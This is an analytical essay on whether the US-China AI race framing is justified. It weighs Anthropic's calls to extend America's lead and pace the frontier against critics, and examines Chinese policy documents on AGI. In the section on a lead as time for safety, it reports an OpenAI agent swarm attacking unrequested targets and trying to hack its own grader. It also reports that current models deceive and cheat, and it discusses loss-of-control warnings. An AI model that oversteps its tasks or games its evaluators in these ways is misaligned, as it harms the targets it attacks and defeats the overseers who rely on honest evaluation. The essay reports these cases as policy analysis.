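Tarun Chhabra, who leads Anthropic's work on national security policy, told the Senate that the US and China compete in AI along three dimensions, the first being the race to build the most powerful models (Chhabra, 2025). He said America was ahead and could stay ahead if it secured enough energy, talent and, above all, compute. He added that the country's military, scientific and economic leadership "may turn on our ability to win the AI frontier".

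All of this could be true even if Beijing had no plan for AGI. Chinese companies are trying to match the best American models, their success depends partly on chips, and Washington has a large say in who gets them. When the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Amodei told Bloomberg that it was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (*Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). If he was right about the stakes, keeping quiet to avoid offending Beijing would have been irresponsible.

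Chhabra's background also partly answers the complaint that AI executives know a lot about models and very little about China. He handled technology policy on President Biden's National Security Council before joining Anthropic, so he presumably saw intelligence that most executives never see.

The easiest reply is that Anthropic has a lot to gain. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was already winning the commercial race when Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September 2026. The company was also preparing to sell shares on the basis of a claimed $30 trillion market. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine.

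A better reply is that Chhabra's description fits companies more obviously than countries. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete to build the most powerful models, and they compete for energy, talent and compute, but nobody concludes that one will subjugate the other. Chhabra said that military leadership "may" depend on having the best model, and the competition between American and Chinese laboratories becomes a national emergency only if it does.

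### The danger of an authoritarian lead

Governments can change their plans much faster than they can build data centres and chip factories. A country that developed AI to run its ports and hospitals could later use it for surveillance or war, and rivals that had trusted its intentions might not have time to catch up. Defenders of the race framing can therefore admit that they don't know what Beijing wants and still insist that the US stay ahead.

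When Anthropic released its *2028* paper, it said AI would soon be powerful enough to let governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and to change the balance of power among nations. It added that democracies had only a limited time to set the terms of the competition.

Amodei developed the military half of this argument in a September 2026 essay. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a reply by a writer on AI and education, reproduces the passage. Amodei agrees with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that if China led in AI, America and everyone else would be in "grave danger". He writes that Chinese projects might neglect alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and lose control of what they build. If they kept control, he writes, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

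Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he says Amodei leaves out the steps between having a better model and dominating other countries. China could lead in robotics while America led in cyber defence. A country also needs minerals, factories, energy and trained military units to build and use drones, however well its model scores on tests. Bauschard would take the warning more seriously if Amodei named a capability, such as cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor recover from.

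Bauschard is right that "a lead in AI" is too vague to base a policy on. But some of the factors he wants considered make a Chinese lead look more dangerous. China has the world's largest manufacturing industry and dominates the processing of many critical minerals, so it might turn a better model into a drone fleet more easily than America could. He also accuses Amodei of assuming that dangerous AI would stay obedient once China had it. This is unfair, since the first possibility Amodei raises is that China would lose control of it.

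Amodei's contrast between careful Americans and careless Chinese is harder to defend. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, says Amodei offers no evidence that Chinese developers are unconcerned about alignment, and notes that OpenAI had just admitted to six more examples of "concerning" behaviour by its models. Amodei himself writes in his own essay that safety incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

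Domestic repression in China is a real danger, but an American lead does little to prevent it, because a government can watch its own citizens with the second-best model. Shultz cites reports that China has already rebuilt much of its surveillance network around AI and given local police "predictive policing" tools. People worried mainly about repression have a reason to keep chips and surveillance equipment from the Chinese government, but much less reason to care whether the best American model is three months ahead or twelve.

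### Whether a lead could be decisive

"Grave danger" is a much weaker claim than decisive strategic advantage, which would be permanent. Aschenbrenner made the stronger claim in "Situational Awareness". He compared a future war over superintelligence to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with far newer weapons defeated Iraq's large army in about 100 hours of ground fighting. He expected AI to squeeze decades of military research into a few years, so a country a year or two behind could end up as outclassed as Iraq.

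He thought this might be true even of a country with nuclear weapons. Superintelligence might find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, design missile defences that few missiles could penetrate, or sabotage an arsenal with swarms of tiny drones. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that nuclear weapons specialists doubt such claims.

Simple arithmetic shows why they might. If a country has 600 nuclear warheads, roughly the number that outside researchers estimated for China in 2025, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, six still get through on average. The chance of stopping them all is 0.99 to the power of 600, or about one in 400. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, there is about a 45 per cent chance that at least one arrives. The attacker would also have to trust these figures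 without having tested the system in a nuclear war.

The calculation assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently. Someone who broke into the system for ordering a launch might disable all 600 together, and then the numbers above would no longer apply. So the dispute is partly about whether superintelligence could find a single weakness shared by a whole arsenal, and whether a defender who feared this could remove the weakness in time, and studying today's models can't settle either question.

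There are many possible outcomes between no advantage and permanent domination. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence because of AGI. The framework allows for a country that becomes richer and better armed through AI but can't dictate terms to everyone else, and for one that builds AGI and loses influence.

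In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman grant the defenders' premise and argue that it defeats the case for racing. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, and both governments know it, the country that is behind has a strong reason to stop the leader before it finishes, by sabotage or war. In the two-player game, the belief that raises the value of winning therefore also lowers the winner's chance of surviving to benefit. Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that Rendall and colleagues also describe, loss of control and a threat to democracy at home. They conclude that each government should prefer mutual restraint to a race, provided it can trust the other to hold back.

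Someone can avoid this problem by saying that the advantage would be large but not decisive. China would then have less reason to start a war over it, but America would also have less reason to accept a serious risk of catastrophe to get there first. People who make the most alarming versions of the race argument, in which second place means the end of freedom, cannot consistently say this.

The size of the lead makes the trap harder to avoid. A growing American lead may reduce the danger of an accident, because it relieves the pressure to cut corners, but it could also make war more likely by provoking the attack that Werner fears. To China, the lead could look "like a closing window", in Bauschard's phrase. FP Analytics gave a similar warning in a March 2025 report that Bauschard cites.

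### A lead as time for safety

In January 2026 Amodei thought slowing AI development was basically impossible, because autocracies would continue if democracies held back. Puel (2026) compares that view, in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*, with what Amodei wrote eight months later: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been improving much faster because it was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including an attempt to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

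He still worried about China, but he now used that worry to set a limit on how much to slow down. In a passage Shultz quotes, he says that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes. If they slow down by more than that, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

This is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of using part of a lead to work on safety at the critical moment. He especially feared that China would steal the weights of a model capable of doing AI research just before that moment. The theft would immediately erase the American lead and leave no time for that safety work, which is one reason both men care so much about security at the laboratories.

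Amodei wants the time for research on dangerous behaviour in AI models. He thinks a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about such behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two of this work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

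But America did not have a year or two to spare. Anthropic had estimated in May that America led by "at least several months", and Graylin put the lead at two or three months. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be about the right length, but it hopes to have that lead by 2028. The swarm that Amodei fears could, by his estimate, arrive in 2027, possibly before America has the lead it needs.

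The lead might allow for more delay than he suggests. His rule assumes that Chinese laboratories would keep going at full speed while American ones slowed down, yet Anthropic says they keep up partly by distilling American models. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that in July the company was still giving this as the reason for the shrinking gap. If Anthropic is right, slower American progress would give Chinese laboratories less to copy, and a month of American delay would shorten the lead by less than a month.

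Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, accepts that time is valuable but thinks Amodei has badly underestimated how much is needed. He argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. No plausible American lead is that long, so in his view an agreement with China is probably unavoidable.

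Lifland also estimates how much delay Anthropic's proposals would cause. In November Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept it up. It also postponed a major training run by six weeks, which Lifland thinks pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects this is a slight underestimate. All of these delays are far shorter than a year, though they are forecasts from one group's model, with wide uncertainty.

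No single company can use America's lead to slow down and work on safety, because its American competitors would overtake it. Amodei's plan therefore needs the leading companies in democratic countries to slow down together, and he admits that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht says that Trump has shown no interest in this and that Congress seems unlikely to act in time.

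### Strength as a way to get an agreement

Amodei's two essays combine restrictions on China with a call to work with it. In September he proposed a three-step plan. AI companies would first give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", and would face the difficulty of checking compliance. The steps did not have to come strictly in that order.

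In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He saw the talks as something like Cold War arms control, Fox News reported in *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* (2026).

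In November, Amodei described the third step differently in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), writing that the United States would coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He now named China, dropped the phrase "to the extent this is possible", and put the chip restrictions in the same sentence as the cooperation. In a footnote, he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He still rejected a pause, saying that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

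The two halves are consistent if China negotiates more seriously when it is losing. Chip controls would preserve the American lead, which would let American companies slow down without being overtaken. China would have little hope of winning, and so more reason to accept limits on both sides.

The Cold War gives this idea some support, though less than it may seem. The first agreement to limit American and Soviet long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A better example for Amodei is the 1987 treaty that abolished both countries' land-based intermediate-range missiles. Soviet negotiators walked out when NATO began putting new American missiles in Europe in 1983, but they came back less than two years later and eventually agreed to scrap the Soviet missiles. However, NATO had offered from the beginning to trade its missiles away, so the pressure worked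 alongside a promise to remove it.

"Holding the line on export controls" contains no such promise. If China expects the controls to continue whatever it agrees to, they give it no reason to agree. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also believe in pressure, but they start from the view that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want America to use "the threat of throttling", or holding China back, to get a deal that restrains both countries. Amodei wants to protect the lead during the negotiations, and probably after them, while Goldstein and Salib see the threat as useful because America could agree not to carry it out.

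Amodei's plan also uses the same lead for two purposes. American companies are supposed to use it for safety work, while American diplomats use it to persuade China that it can't win. Each month the companies use shortens the lead available to the diplomats by a month. The plan could still work if China agreed quickly, or if the controls widened the gap faster than the companies used it up.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard for an international agreement. If China still seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. So even Lifland, who thinks Amodei is far too timid about slowing down, would race if diplomacy failed.

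Some agreements need much less trust. According to Shultz, Amodei told CBS News that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to produce biological weapons. Neither side would fall behind by signing it. An agreement to slow down AI development would lock in, or at least affect, who is ahead, and it would be much harder to verify. Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, says the science of verifying what AI companies are doing is still at a very early stage. American strength cannot make up for that, because even a confident leader wants proof that its rival has stopped.

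Amodei's language may not help either. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser says it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The writer cites research in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat, but admits that it studied ordinary people, not leaders. The research is therefore better evidence that harsh words make American voters less likely to support a deal than that they would keep Chinese officials from negotiating. Chinese officials did dismiss Amodei's September proposal at once, but Singer thinks their position could change if Chinese companies start to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

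### A rivalry that softer words would not end

According to the realist school of international relations, great powers fear one another because no higher authority can protect them. They judge a rival mainly by what it can do, since promises can be broken and governments change. On this view, the United States and China would compete over AI because it matters to their armies and economies. They were already in conflict over Taiwan and trade before any executive wrote an essay about AGI, and Chinese planners would notice American data centres even if they had never read anything from OpenAI.

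Even some critics of race rhetoric accept most of this. Bauschard describes the two countries as powerful states with conflicting economic, military and geopolitical interests. Singer says China responded with hostility to the slowdown proposals partly because of its "fierce opposition" to being contained economically. If that is the real grievance, Beijing would still object to Amodei's request for chip restrictions even if he softened the language of his essays.

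Rival governments can still choose what they race to build, however. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that largely stopped them from competing to build defences against long-range missiles, though they remained enemies. Each had come to believe that such defences would only lead the other to build more missiles. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew. Two hostile governments could similarly decide that a race to superintelligence was a bad idea, or that it was their only hope, and what people tell them about the technology might affect their decision.

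The claim that the companies' words change little is also hard to reconcile with the claim that officials need to hear them. Defenders can hold both views if they think the words influence Washington but not Beijing. That position is reasonable, and it would mean the companies had not provoked China directly, but they could still have done so by influencing US policy. To rule that out, defenders would also have to argue that Washington would have adopted the same policies anyway, or that China would have behaved the same way without those policies.

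### What the defenders disagree about

People who agree that America must win have drawn opposite conclusions about what it should sell to China. Anthropic wants to deny Chinese companies advanced chips, while Nvidia and David Sacks want the world, including China, to run on American chips. In remarks reported by Analytics India Magazine, Amodei summarised the sellers' argument as the claim that America has to supply the Chinese with chips to "bind them into US supply chains".

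The case for selling chips to China is that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software would find it expensive to switch to a Chinese supplier. Their money would fund American research instead of Nvidia's Chinese competitors, and Washington could threaten to cut them off later. Amodei replies that this may make sense for telecoms equipment but not for AI, which is far more powerful. Chips that China has already bought would also keep working after a cut-off, which weakens the threat, but refusing to sell gives Chinese companies more reason to buy Chinese chips.

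Much of the disagreement about selling chips to China is about whether, and how soon, AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage. If countries will compete in AI for decades, making China dependent on American products could serve American interests. But if AI will soon do most of the research into better AI, and a lead at that stage could be decisive, every chip sold in the next few years might help China take the lead.

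Defenders are also divided over slowing down. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Altman, Elon Musk and the head of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's September proposal, but that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had come out against a slowdown two days earlier. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump against the idea in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei had warned about China for two years, and people who shared his fear now used it to argue against his proposal.

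The US government has not chosen between these camps. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice in American technology controls between making deals with China and strictly enforcing the limits on chips and compute. Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, who wrote it, treated recursive self-improvement as central to the debate and thought a middle path more likely than either option.

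## What the Chinese government says and does about AGI

The critics' charge is wrong if China was already racing to AGI when Americans began to say it was. A government can want AGI eventually without racing to it. If China were racing, its leaders would probably expect AGI within years, not decades, and would put unusual amounts of money and compute into building it before the United States does. Beijing has published plans, speeches and commentaries on AI since 2017, but specialists who have studied them still disagree about whether they describe such an effort.

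### A term with two meanings

Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), which is often translated as "artificial general intelligence". The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two, 通用, mean "general" in the sense of "for general use". The phrase can therefore mean AGI as Altman uses the term, or "general-purpose AI", a system that does many tasks instead of one, as ChatGPT already did in 2022. The European Union's AI Act has rules for "general-purpose AI models", and this is not generally taken as evidence that the EU is racing to AGI.

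Translators have to choose whether Chinese leaders are calling for "general-purpose AI" or "AGI", and English readers usually never learn that there was a choice. A call for general-purpose AI may mean only that China needs its own ChatGPT, whereas AGI is something nobody had built at the time.

Chinese writers have a clearer term for superintelligence, 超级人工智能. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"; Peng and Zeng, 2026), a dialogue in the Communist Party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, treats it separately from general AI. Some Chinese writers now define AGI much as Americans do. *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*, an August 2026 opinion piece from the Chinese business news service Yicai Global, defines it by human-level performance across a broad range of abilities. The translation problem is therefore worst for older documents,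 which also matter most for judging whether China was racing before American executives said so.

### The 2017 plan and the first mention of general AI

The State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan set a target of leading in AI by 2030 but gave no date for AGI. Johnson (2025) nevertheless traces the state's pursuit of AGI to this plan in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. He cites one of the plan's research topics, "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", and its call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities".

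The words "general artificial intelligence" are there, as Johnson says, but they name one topic in a long list. Generalisation is a weaker sign than it sounds. A machine-learning model generalises if it works on examples that were not in its training data, and engineers want that from a face-recognition system as much as from AGI.

In the following years, the Chinese government put other technologies ahead of AGI. In 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, staged a debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic", who doubts it. The Skeptic recalls that the government favoured facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation. A much-promoted "AI megaproject" spent only about $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects.

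In October 2018 Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Party. CSIS, which translates material from such sessions, says they can signal which issues senior leaders consider important. Xi called AI "a key strategic lever" in global technological competition and told scientists to venture into its "uncharted zones". Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI but says the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". That reads a lot into the speech. Xi was plainly saying that China had to compete in AI, much as Zuckerberg had told American senators earlier that year that the US had to.

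The Politburo first used the term 通用人工智能 (general AI) in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. It called for developing general AI and an "innovation ecosystem" around it, and for paying attention to the risks. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that everyone was talking about AGI by then, so the leaders must at least have discussed AI with human-level intelligence. The Skeptic replies that Party and state media usually explain what a big announcement meant, and points to a *People's Daily* article from a couple of months later. The article referred to the Politburo meeting and distinguished specialised AI from general-purpose AI, which can do many tasks and which it described as still in its "early stages".

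The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology added general AI to a round of funding, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects aimed to set up data centres with 1,024 AI chips each by 2025, about 1 per cent of the size of the 100,000-chip clusters American companies were building by then.

Local governments were keener on AGI. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to work on "general intelligent agents" with people's core cognitive abilities. This is the clearest case of a Chinese state body using 通用 ("general") to mean something like AGI. In May 2023, the city issued measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan and co-hosted a competition for more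 than 300 teams, some of which could win millions of dollars in subsidies. In April 2025, Shanghai divided general AI into subfields such as embodied, scientific and brain-inspired intelligence.

The Skeptic replies that the details of the local programmes mostly concern healthcare, government services, city management and self-driving cars. A company that wins a subsidy in a contest for general AI applications may only be giving a hospital a chatbot. But this objection doesn't account for the Beijing institute, which has received official money for research on human-like intelligence since before most of the American statements about a race to AGI.

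### Xi's 2025 speech, AI Plus and the five-year plan

Xi led another Politburo session on AI in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1. Johnson regards the session as a turning point, "a tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon". Xi wanted China to 占领先机、赢得优势, which Johnson translates as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". The Chinese phrase is about moving early, though "decisive" makes it sound as if Xi had a decisive strategic advantage in mind. Elsewhere in the same study, Johnson translates the phrase as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". Xi also called for AI hardware and software under Chinese control, and told officials to emphasise applications.

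Xi Jinping did not want every province rushing into AI at once. In July 2025 he asked a conference on urban policy whether they should all be developing AI, computing power and new energy vehicles.

The State Council published AI Plus that August. Its goal was for AI devices, applications and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and to be everywhere by 2035. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the German think tank MERICS, describes the figures as aspirations that guide where Party officials and companies direct their efforts.

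These targets measure how widely AI is used, and China could reach 90 per cent with phones and office software that run models well short of AGI. Johnson still sees "AGI-linked targets" in AI Plus because it supports AI models for science, companies built around AI, and agents in public administration. But he calls these capabilities "AGI-adjacent", and none of the passages he quotes from the plan mentions AGI. An agent in public administration can, for instance, process building permits without being able to do most intellectual work as well as a skilled person.

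In March 2026, China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project, notes that it was the first such plan since the current kind of AI became popular and since the US and its partners restricted chip exports. Hongqi Wengao's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("What we need more as AI grows stronger"), a set of essays in a Party theory magazine, quotes the plan's main passage on digital technology. In that passage, the government says it intends to use China's plentiful data, complete range of industries and many practical uses for AI to "deepen and expand" AI Plus and raise productivity.

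The plan also mentions exploring paths to general AI. This goes further than AI Plus, and it adopts nationally an aim that the city of Beijing stated in nearly the same words in 2023. But exploring paths means funding research, without a commitment to achieve general AI by a particular date. The plural "paths" also suggests that officials have not settled on how general AI will come about. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), a collection of interviews with specialists, quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab as saying that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to need contact with the physical world. American researchers more often expect it to come from software improving itself. If Qian is right, a Chinese robotics laboratory could be pursuing AGI in earnest, and an American looking for giant data centres would miss it.

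The use of AI in science is the part of the new plan closest to recursive self-improvement. The Party's proposal for the plan said that China should "lead a paradigm shift in scientific research with AI". *《求是》发文探讨人工智能引领科研范式变革* (2026) ("*Qiushi* on how AI is leading a change in the way science works"), a September item in the Party's theory journal, connects this shift with overtaking rivals "asymmetrically". AI that speeds up science in general might speed up AI research too, but Arcesati's examples of the work so far are in climate science, medicine, nuclear energy and astrophysics.

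### What each reading rests on

Sheehan, the Carnegie specialist who doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, thinks Americans interpret China's policy through their own expectations. He told Thompson that people in the US respond to every new result or accident by asking whether AGI is close. Xi, he said, sees AI as something that improves a huge number of industries, and China's leaders look at new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, and Graham Webster of DigiChina also think China's policy is mainly to spread the use of AI across industries.

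Sheehan says AI is now "far and away" the technology that Chinese leaders care most about, and official writers discuss it in openly competitive terms. Yu (2026), the head of a state research academy, writes in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately understanding the frontier of AI development and the competitive landscape") that Xi considers faster AI development a strategic question. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by *Qiushi*'s economics desk, places China in the "first tier" of countries in AI. Americans who say that China is competing hard in AI can point to all of this, but it doesn't show that Beijing is aiming for AGI.

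William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, have argued for years that China is really pursuing AGI. To test whether the ambitions announced in 2017 were genuine, CSET searched Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022, in Chinese and English, for research related to AGI. Most of the AI papers were about routine applications, but CSET also found a significant body of work on "AGI precursor technologies". This work came from a broad range of institutions, with the greatest concentration around Beijing. Foreign scientists contributed but were not the main drivers. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine.

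This is good evidence that many Chinese scientists were interested in AGI before ChatGPT made it popular. It is weaker evidence about the government, because scientists choose many of their own topics. The result also depends on which technologies count as precursors to AGI, which nobody can know for certain until someone builds it. The same method would find plenty of such research at American universities, but that would not show that the US government was racing to build AGI.

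Johnson's strongest argument is that Beijing can pursue both diffusion and AGI. Widespread use of AI brings in money and political support, and advanced research might eventually give the state AGI under its own control. People who see only diffusion sometimes conclude from each new plan for AI in factories that Beijing doesn't want AGI, which doesn't follow.

But Johnson makes the opposite mistake and reads almost any AI policy as a step towards AGI. In June 2025, for example, the industry ministry told its officials to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models". Johnson takes this as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy. The Chinese wording is hardly ambiguous, though, since "general" contrasts with "industry-specific" and so refers to a model like ChatGPT, as opposed to one for running a steelworks.

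ChinaTalk's debaters often agree on the facts and draw opposite conclusions from them.

| What happened | The Believer's reading | The Skeptic's reading |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's founder met Premier Li Qiang and Xi in early 2025 | The state was backing a company that wants AGI | Hardware companies got the best seats, and Li's annual report that year promised applications |
| Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang rejected "unrestrained international competition" | He wanted to avoid alarming the Americans | Governments in a race don't talk like this |
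| Baidu waited months in 2023 for permission to release its chatbot | Cautious officials can still believe in AGI | Beijing will delay AI to keep control of it |
| China started a new $47 billion chip fund | The country was going all in | Chips have many economic and military uses |

ChinaTalk concludes that the Skeptic has the better case, especially about the government, and finds "no clear evidence that senior policymakers believe in short AGI timelines". Its test is demanding, since leaders would have to believe both that AI better than people at essentially all mental work is likely within years and that this justifies very large investments. Johnson's test is much less demanding. It requires only that AGI is a goal of the state and that leaders think China can reach it. He connects that goal with official milestones running to 2035.

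Most of what Johnson and ChinaTalk say about the government is therefore compatible. The Chinese state funds some research on AGI and would like to have it, but has published nothing that amounts to a plan to build it first. Some American specialists have become less sure that this will last, mainly because of Chinese companies' stated aims.

### Money and compute

In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years. The bank's chairman said that large models were shaping the world's political and economic order, and officials from every major ministry concerned attended. ChinaTalk's Believer considers this a real commitment. But it comes to $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year planned for Stargate, the data centre project led by OpenAI. Some of the Chinese money was to come as loans and insurance,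 and it was to cover robotics, drones, new materials and manufacturing with living cells as well as AI models. The Skeptic adds that state banks prefer safer borrowers than a laboratory trying to invent AGI.

The way China distributed its AI chips is better evidence of its government's view of AGI than the number it had. By the estimate the Skeptic uses, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for about ten clusters of 100,000, but nobody in China was building a cluster that size. The chips were in many smaller data centres, and a lot of them were idle much of the time. The Believer blames export controls and says that China would build huge clusters if it had the chips. Controls can explain why China had fewer and worse chips than the United States, but not why it scattered the ones it had. A government convinced that AGI would decide its future could have ordered the chips'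 owners to pool them.

Xi invokes "two bombs, one satellite", the state programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. ChinaTalk found no sign in early 2025 that he had started a similar effort for AGI. In September 2026 Thompson still described China as well behind the United States in compute and data centre construction. That gap is evidence of China's means more than its aims, since a country with fewer resources may want AGI just as much.

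Beijing's chip policy is better evidence of how its leaders see AGI. It has been encouraging data centres to switch from American chips to Chinese ones, and Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that it planned up to 500 billion yuan (about €60 billion) in further subsidies for the semiconductor industry. When the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, Xi was "not exactly jubilant", in Arcesati's words. Beijing preferred to allow controlled use of foreign chips for advanced work while Huawei and other Chinese suppliers caught up. Its leaders would probably have bought as many H200s as they could if they thought the next two or three years would decide which country dominates the world.

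Avoiding reliance on Nvidia is a reasonable policy for a long contest but makes little sense for a sprint, though someone who thinks China is racing could argue that Washington might cut off supplies just before the finish. *Chinese political journal calls for 'patient capital' amid AI investment frenzy* (Ma, 2026) reports that *Qiushi* ran three commentaries in a row that July in favour of long-term funding for new technology. This also suggests that officials were planning for many years of work.

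### Secrecy and travel

In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that these experts might reveal confidential information, and that the US might have them arrested and use them as bargaining chips. Many in China believe this happened to a Huawei executive whom Canada detained in 2018 at American request.

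The report fits the idea that China is racing to AGI, but it fits other explanations equally well. Governments guard scientists whose work they think is important to national security, and a country would have the same reasons to keep its chip designers at home. The fear of arrest has nothing to do with AGI.

The openness of Chinese AI is harder to reconcile with a race for permanent dominance. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so anyone can download them, including the American military. *China's AI Strategy*, by the scholar Di, presents open models as a way to win over foreign developers and poorer countries, and compares this to Mao's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside. This is an ambitious plan for influence, but a government that believed the first to AGI would rule everyone else would have good reason to stop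 its companies from giving their models away. The strongest sign of a change would be an order from Beijing to keep their best models secret.

### The "intelligence explosion" article

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* published an article about AI escaping human control. The article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post by a writer on AI safety and China. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

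*Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, publishes Xi's speeches. One issue opened with an extract from his January 2026 speech to the Politburo on future industries (Manoj, *Deep dive into Qiushi's latest edition*). When the journal printed his speech on basic research in September, its publication was the top item on the national television news (Cowhig 2026, *2026 April/September*).

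An article by someone other than Xi carries less weight than one of his speeches, but it shows at least that senior editors found the argument acceptable. jacquesthibs warns that some readers may take the November piece as the journal's own view rather than as a shift in policy. The piece also didn't call for slower development.

The article's key term raises another translation problem. It used 智能爆发, which some Chinese readers understood as a looser "intelligence burst", since 爆发 can mean an outburst or a sudden surge. The usual translation of "intelligence explosion", the British mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea of machines designing ever better machines, is 智能爆炸, where 爆炸 means an explosion like a bomb's. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026) ("Recursive self-improvement becomes AI's new buzzword"), an article on a Chinese business site, uses 智能爆炸 when it explains Good's theory. The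 choice of word matters less here than it did in 2023, because a warning that machines with their own goals might threaten human survival is alarming with either term.

AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had been preparing for loss of control for some time. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must stay under human control, and compared it to a fine horse that has to run "both fast and steady". A commentary on the website of the journal Qiushi, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) ("Let the fine horse of AI run both fast and steady"), explained that AI needs both because it would stagnate without speed and be reckless without steadiness.

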